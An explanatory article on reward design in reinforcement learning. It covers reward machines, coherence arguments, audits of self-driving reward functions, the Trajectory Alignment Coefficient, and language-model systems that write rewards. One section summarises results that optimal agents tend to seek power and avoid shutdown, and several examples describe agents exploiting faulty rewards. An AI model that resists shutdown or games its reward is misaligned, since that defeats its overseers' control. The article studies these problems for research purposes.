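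The table also helps the agent learn. Because the agent knows the machine's rules, it can work out what reward and stage a step it made without coffee would have produced with coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to update the agent's estimates for every stage after each step.

The number of states is the number of positions times the number of stages. The coffee task has two stages before it ends, so five cells become ten states. If the robot had ten errands to run in any order, the machine would have to record which ones were done. That takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 stages, so a building with 100 cells would need 102,400 states. If the order were fixed, 11 stages would be enough. The designer also has to know in advance which events matter and make sure the robot can detect them.

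### When any behaviour maximises some reward

If rewards may depend on anything that has happened, the reward hypothesis becomes easier to defend but rules out less behaviour. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, uses this point to question a common argument about advanced AI. The argument starts from the fact that an agent with inconsistent preferences can suffer guaranteed losses. For example, an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples might pay a small fee for each trade and end up with the fruit it started with. On this argument, a very capable agent would avoid such losses, so it should look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal could be dangerous.

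Shah replies that every policy maximises some utility function over histories. Given a policy, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A robot that constantly twitches is an expected utility maximiser if its utility function gives 1 for each twitch, because it then earns the maximum of 1 at every step. Nobody can show that it loses anything by its own preferences. So knowing that an agent maximises some utility function is not enough to conclude that it pursues a goal in the ordinary sense.

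For a policy that depends only on the current state, the same construction needs no history. A designer can assign a reward of 1 to the policy's chosen action in each state and 0 to every other action. Any single deterministic policy of this kind is therefore optimal under some Markov reward function, as long as rewards may depend on actions. The impossibility results by Abel and colleagues concern sets and orderings of policies, where one reward function has to satisfy several comparisons at once.

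What the rewards depend on also affects predictions about power-seeking. According to Turner and Tadepalli's summary of a 2021 result by Turner and colleagues, most reward functions in fully observable environments have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown. In a small invented example, an agent first chooses whether to switch itself off, then presses one of three buttons. Each button leads to a different lasting state if the agent is on and does nothing if it is off.

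| What the reward scores | Outcomes after switching off | Outcomes after staying on | Chance that the best outcome requires staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| The full record of actions and results | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |

The last column assumes the rewards are drawn at random. If the rewards score the final state, staying switched on is usually better because it gives access to three of the four outcomes. If they score the full history of actions, pressing different buttons while switched off counts as different outcomes, and staying on loses its advantage. A proof based on rewards for states therefore doesn't automatically apply to rewards for histories.

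Another limit of the 2021 result is that real agents don't see everything or act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli find similar tendencies in many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing the agent's target can redirect its choices.

Several writers have defended a link between consistent preferences and goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but considers it incomplete. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the pressure to be consistent still pushes agents towards goals, meaning that they consistently make certain favoured outcomes more likely. Others argue that because developers usually score outcomes, an agent that goes round in circles gets a low score and training steers it away from doing so.

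The appeal to training is persuasive, but it relies on an added premise about how people build agents, which isn't part of the theorems on consistent preferences. Shah accepts that nobody would build the twitching robot and treats what people will build as a separate question. Shah also expects an agent that maximises an explicit utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because a function that somebody can write down has to be fairly simple. Reinforcement learning agents train on explicit reward functions, so the example of the twitching robot offers little reassurance about an agent that successfully maximises a simple reward for outcomes.

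A designer has to decide how much history the reward function should depend on. The coffee machine's table adds one fact, whether the robot has collected the coffee. That is enough to express the task, and a robot that twitches in the corridor still gets no reward.

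## Checking and building rewards from whole trajectories

Judging which of two complete runs went better is often easier than deciding what each state is worth. P25 scored the four conditions in Hungry Thirsty one at a time, but never had to compare two runs like these. The numbers are invented but close to what commuting and waiting would produce with food and water 9 steps apart.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
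|---|---|---|
| Steps fed, not thirsty | 70 | 0 |
| Steps hungry and thirsty | 65 | 0 |
| Steps hungry, not thirsty | 65 | 200 |
| Return under P25's rewards | 24.5 | 60 |

P25 knew that the aim was to keep the agent fed and would surely have picked run 1. The last row shows the mistake without any training. When people compare short clips, their choices depend on what they expect to happen next. Complete runs also avoid this problem, because nothing follows them. If two complete runs share a starting state and moves are deterministic, the summed-reward, added-value and regret models all rank them the same way.

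### The crash that earns more than staying parked

Knox and colleagues applied this check to published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared driving well until a crash halfway through the trip with staying parked. In an example from Knox's slides, the crashing car gets +1 for each of four steps of progress and −1 for crashing on the fifth, for a total of +3, while the parked car gets 0.

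Nine of the ten papers they examined most closely gave enough information to estimate both returns. In seven of these, the crash had the higher return. One of the seven described its task as a racing video game, where a crash matters less. In another, by Min and colleagues, a car gets 0.5 per step for driving at 60 km/h and loses 10 for a collision, so 20 steps of driving make up for the crash.

A designer who watches trained agents could easily miss this fault. Most such reward functions score a completed drive higher than a crash, so an agent that can drive well has no reason to crash. The wrong order matters when the agent can't yet drive safely and must choose between driving dangerously and not driving.

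Shaping makes the returns harder to check. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers they surveyed, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. A lane-change penalty discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten papers they studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight described its shaping rewards separately from its true rewards.

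### How much risk a reward function accepts

Two reward functions passed the crash test, but ranking three certain outcomes correctly says little about risk. To measure risk, Knox and colleagues calculate an indifference point. This is the probability of success, p, at which driving has the same expected return as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

They then convert p into a distance. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in the crash covers half the distance, so

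kilometres per collision = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × length of a trip.

In the car example from the first section, success has a return of 10 and staying parked has a return of 0. Suppose each trip is 10 km long.

| Return of a crash | Indifference point | Kilometres per collision |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.833 | 55 |
| −90 | 0.9 | 95 |
| −9,990 | 0.999 | 9,995 |

With a reward of −50 per crash, any car that drives more than 55 km between collisions earns more on average than a parked car. A designer may not know whether −50 is harsh enough, but can see that a crash every 55 km is unacceptable.

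Knox and colleagues compared the published reward functions with accident figures for American drivers. As a very low standard, they estimated the collision rate of a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, assuming that alcohol makes a crash 37 times as likely. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car with 2,000 times that collision rate would be acceptable.

The comparison is rough, and some of the tasks differ from ordinary driving. For example, the reward function by Isele and colleagues covers only crossing an intersection. Without its step penalty, one crash cancels the reward from ten successful crossings. If a crossing is 50 metres long, the break-even rate is one collision every 525 metres. Intersections are more dangerous than most stretches of road, but hardly thousands of times more dangerous.

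One objection to a severe collision penalty is that an agent early in training could learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. The temporary penalty is then a form of shaping, and the definition of the task doesn't change. The designer also has to check whether the learning algorithm clips rewards, a problem Knox warns about. If an algorithm limits every reward to between −1 and 1, a collision penalty of 1,000,000 shrinks to the same size as a reward of 1 for arriving.

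Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balancing Progress and Safety* that reward design for driving still gets too little attention, and that penalising only collisions ignores the risky actions that lead up to them. If we judge a reward by how it scores whole trajectories, a penalty for near misses needs a justification. The penalty measures an outcome if near misses frighten passengers and pedestrians, but it is shaping if its only purpose is to teach the car to avoid collisions.

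### Scoring the agreement

A single wrong pair proves that a reward function has a fault, but a designer who is adjusting weights also needs to know whether the last change helped. Muslimani and colleagues propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which applies a version of Kendall's tau to pairs of trajectories, or of gambles over trajectories. A person says which of each pair is better, and the designer calculates which has the higher expected return. Then

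TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)],

where P is the number of pairs on which the two agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X counts the pairs that only the returns leave tied, and Y those that only the person considers equal. Like tau, TAC runs from −1 to 1.

The car with returns of 10, 0 and −50 is an example, where the gamble has a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash.

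| Pair | Person's choice | Expected returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or parked | Success | 10 and 0 | Agree |
| Parked or crash | Parked | 0 and −50 | Agree |
| Success or gamble | Success | 10 and 4 | Agree |
| Parked or gamble | Parked | 0 and 4 | Disagree |

TAC is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. If the designer lowers the return of a crash to −90, the gamble is worth 0 and ties with staying parked, so TAC rises to 3/√(4 × 3), or about 0.87. If the designer lowers it to −91, TAC reaches 1.

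That perfect score covers only the four pairs. A crash penalty of −91 still makes a collision every 96 km acceptable on 10 km trips, and the table includes no pair with a risk that small. TAC also gives every pair the same weight, so wrongly preferring a trip that crashes lowers the score no more than misordering two nearly identical drives.

Unlike earlier measures for comparing reward functions, TAC doesn't require the designer to know the true reward function. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change TAC. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either in tasks without an end, provided that the trajectories start from the same distribution of states.

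### Two small studies

Muslimani and colleagues had 11 practitioners choose between ready-made reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, and showed them TAC scores for some of the choices. Participants picked a reward function that produced good behaviour at a 41% higher rate with the scores than without them. The scores also cut reported mental workload by a factor of 1.5, and 82% of participants preferred having them.

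Choosing a reward function is easier than writing one, so a second study asked practitioners to set the weights themselves. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. Its reward function is a weighted sum of eight terms. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips. Eleven practitioners with advanced degrees watched 15 of these pairs to learn what the expert wanted, then tuned the eight weights.

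After each change, every participant saw the returns of both runs in each pair. Six of the 11 also saw the TAC score. The researchers then trained agents on each person's final reward function and tested them on 125 landings.

| | With TAC | Without TAC |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 5 |
| Mean rate of landing on the pad | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Standard error | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mean number of weight adjustments | 44 | 50 |

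The difference in landings was statistically significant (p = 0.042), and the TAC group reported a 30% lower workload. But the groups were very small. The mean and standard error for the group without TAC are consistent with one person's reward function always working and the other four never working. In that case, a second working reward function would have doubled the group's mean to 0.40.

The study also tests only the effect of a number that summarizes how well the returns agree with the expert. Both groups could check this agreement pair by pair, but only one group got the number. Designers usually train agents between changes to the reward, but neither group did because it would have taken too long for a study session. The study therefore doesn't show whether trajectory comparisons work better than ordinary trial and error.

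With 44 adjustments on average, TAC did not make tuning quick. Muslimani and colleagues went on to let a program do the tuning. TAC itself changes only when a pair switches order, which gives standard training methods nothing to follow. They replace it with a smooth version, Soft-TAC, in which each pair contributes

tanh(α × [return of the preferred run − return of the other run]).

This lies between −1 and 1, and a large α brings it close to plain agreement or disagreement. The bounds limit the damage from a wrong label. If the learned reward contradicts a pair's label by 20 points, the usual training loss for that pair is about 20, while the Soft-TAC loss can't exceed 2. But such a pair hardly affects training even when its label is right. In Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, Soft-TAC matched or beat the usual loss. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, it was better at capturing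 distinct driving styles.

### From objectives to outcomes to weights

Both studies gave participants the terms of the reward function. A designer who isn't given them also has to decide what to count. Knox says reward design has no best practices yet, but he sketches a procedure. The designer picks the simplest outcomes that separate success from failure, finds a per-step reward for each outcome that adds up to its total over the run, and tunes the weights until the outcomes are in the right order.

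Shi and Knox turn this sketch into a formal method with three stages. In the first, the designer lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. For example, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, so "minimise time" replaces it. Asking why would have led P25 from thirst to hunger. The designer then finds something measurable for each fundamental objective that remains, such as the length of the trip in seconds.

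The second stage removes redundant measurements. The designer draws a graph of which outcomes cause which, and an algorithm finds the set that covers every outcome with the least measurement effort. An outcome is covered if the set includes it or covers all its direct causes. Replacing an outcome with its causes can bring back the original problem, because causes are often means to the designer's goal rather than the goal itself. In Hungry Thirsty, thirst and distance from the food both cause hunger, so a weighted sum of the two could again reward an agent for staying at the water.

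The third stage sets the weights from judgments about which of two hypothetical runs is better. Suppose the only outcomes are time and cost, and a passenger values a minute at somewhere between $0 and $2. The first question is whether a trip would be better if it were ten minutes shorter and cost $10 more. If so, a minute is worth at least $1, and the next question uses $15 instead. Each answer halves the range, so eight questions narrow it to less than a cent. With more outcomes, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

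Shi and Knox point out that the answers never conflict, because each question splits the range left by the earlier answers. But this means the method can't detect a mistaken answer. Suppose a minute is worth $1.20 to the passenger, but they accidentally say yes to $15. The range becomes $1.50 to $2, and correct answers after that can lower the estimate only to $1.50.

Each outcome also has to be a sum over the steps of the run. Trip time is, but peak acceleration, one of the suggested measures, is a maximum. A designer can handle this by including the highest acceleration so far in the state and penalising only increases in it, so that the penalties add up to the peak. Shi and Knox present their method as theory, without an experiment or a user study.

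### Comparing runs that never happened

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested a similar idea in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. Their method, EARS, is meant for tasks where trying out policies is expensive or dangerous. It begins with a conversation between two copies of a language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. Together they write a few measurable features as code and guess the range of each feature's total over a run.

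EARS then generates hypothetical runs by drawing a total for each feature from its range. For a pandemic, one run might have few critical cases and a long lockdown, while another has more cases and looser rules. A person or program compares the totals of two runs, such as the number of days in lockdown, and picks the better run, without having to score individual days. EARS selects the pairs whose ranking is most uncertain given the answers so far, and uses the answers to fit a weight to each feature.

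The three test domains were setting lockdown rules over 192 steps, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes over 5,760 steps, and controlling self-driving cars on a motorway over 300 steps. In each domain, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to recover two known reward functions. A program answered the comparisons using the known function, with some random errors. They measured success by the TAC between the known and recovered functions on 500 real runs.

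For comparison, they asked a language model to write the reward function directly. They gave it no description of the objectives, a realistic description like one a careful person might write, or a very detailed description based on the code of the known function. The table gives mean TAC over three repetitions for four of the six targets.

| Target | Written from realistic description | Written from detailed description | EARS, 2,000 comparisons |
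|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, no political cost | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Insulin, health first | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Insulin, cost first | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Traffic, mean speed | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A detailed description often helped no more than none. For the health-first insulin target, the language model scored 0.16 without a description and 0.21 with the detailed one, a difference well within the variation between repetitions. That description mentioned that risk depends on a non-linear transformation of blood glucose but didn't specify the transformation, so the model had to guess it. For mean speed, which takes one sentence to explain, the detailed description raised the score from 0.67 to 1.00.

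The known reward functions couldn't score imagined runs directly, so the researchers fitted a stand-in to the known ranking of 500 runs. They later used the same runs for testing, so the EARS scores may be somewhat too favorable.

A second experiment avoids this problem by giving a language model the realistic description and having it answer the comparisons instead of writing the reward function. On the health-first insulin target, TAC rose from 0.27 to 0.85 when the same kind of model used the same text to compare totals, and P25 might have done better this way too. This approach did worse than writing the reward function directly on the other traffic target, which also rewards safe distances, and it needs many more calls to the language model.

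### Trial and error by machine

Most systems that use language models to write reward functions also train agents on them. Eureka does this, and newer systems change how it searches and what it looks at. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises the attempts as a tree, where each node holds a reward function, the reasoning behind it and the result of training on it. The language model can change a promising function's terms or weights, combine it with other successful ones, or deliberately try something different. The paper reports better results than earlier systems of this kind on 17 simulated tasks, including walking and handling objects.

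*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds video of the trained agents to the evidence used to revise rewards. Its system, RDA, splits an instruction into subtasks, writes a reward for each, trains agents and uses a model that can interpret images to review videos of the results. In one task, a humanoid had to push a package to a target. Eureka's agent threw the package. An early RDA agent got it to the target, but by leaning on it with its torso. After reviewing the video, RDA rewrote the reward function so that forward motion of the package was rewarded only while both hands were touching it.

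On four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for following instructions, against 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the benchmark's hand-written rewards. RDA completed the tasks 42% of the time, slightly less often than Eureka. Adding the video analysis to a Eureka-style system raised its instruction score from 0.35 to 0.82 on the two tasks tested, so watching behaviour evidently reveals faults that don't show up in summary numbers.

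GPT-4.1, a language model, produced the instruction scores by rating five videos of each policy. The comparison with hand-written rewards is also uneven, because Lee and colleagues wrote the humanoid instructions themselves, while the people who designed the hand-written rewards had never seen these instructions, which GPT-4.1 used to score the policies.

These systems automate the driving researchers' trial and error, using computing time instead of labour. For each humanoid task, RDA runs five rounds with eight reward functions each, so one repetition takes 40 training runs. The reward functions could still overfit to the learning algorithm. RDA trained every policy with the same algorithm, so its results don't show whether the reward functions would work with another.

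Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. In the first, designers learn something about what they want by watching an agent, and change the reward function only to reflect that. In the second, they tune shaping rewards after defining the true reward separately. RF-Agent is close to the second case, since it evaluates every policy with a fixed task metric and changes only the rewards used for training. But that metric has to be right, because one that checks only where the package ends up will count throwing it there as a success.

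RDA's rewards for subtasks can also conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball repeatedly discouraged the agent from learning to throw it.

### What the comparisons can miss

Comparing trajectories depends on people judging them well, and there is little evidence that they can. EARS has never used human answers, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason about runs that may be physically impossible. They let the runs in each pair differ in at most two features, hoping this makes the choice easier. At ten seconds each, 2,000 comparisons would still take a person about five and a half hours. Small risks are particularly hard to judge, which is one reason to compare indifference points with accident statistics instead of relying on intuition.

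Even perfect judgements cover only the runs that people compare. Suppose one run in a thousand contains an exploit that the reward function ranks first and any person would rank last. An agent that finds the exploit will use it every time, but a random sample of 500 runs misses it 61% of the time. If the sample includes one such run, it affects only 499 of the 124,750 possible pairs, so TAC is still about 0.992 if everything else agrees.

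This limits what the EARS results show. The 500 test runs came from agents trained on the known reward function, so they are unlikely to include whatever an agent would do to exploit the recovered one. The researchers trained no agents on the recovered functions because of the resources it would have taken. A high TAC also doesn't mean that the known reward function is sound. The language model scored 1.00 for mean speed by reproducing the kind of reward that led other simulated cars to block the on-ramps.

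A designer can deliberately search for loops that raise the return. The robot at the junction gets a reward of 1 for each lap and 10 for reaching the goal, without discounting. If every sampled run either goes straight to the goal or makes up to nine laps without reaching it, the direct runs have the highest return, as they should. Adding a run that makes one lap and then goes to the goal exposes the fault, because its return is 11, compared with 10 for the direct route. Knox and colleagues recommend testing suspicious behaviour in trained agents the same way, by removing the bad part of a run, changing nothing else and checking whether the return falls.

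Missing features are harder to find. Knox and colleagues judged that all ten driving reward functions lacked at least one thing that matters, such as passenger comfort. The Lunar Lander study assumed that its eight terms were enough. EARS depends heavily on its choice of features. When the researchers replaced the features from the conversation with raw simulator measurements, TAC on the cost-first insulin target fell from 0.71 to 0.07.

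Real runs can reveal a missing feature, but imagined runs can't, because they contain only the chosen features. If two real runs have the same total for every feature and a person clearly prefers one, no choice of weights will score the preferred run higher. For the humanoid, videos of a pushed package and a thrown package arriving at the same spot after the same number of steps would show that the designer needs to measure something else.
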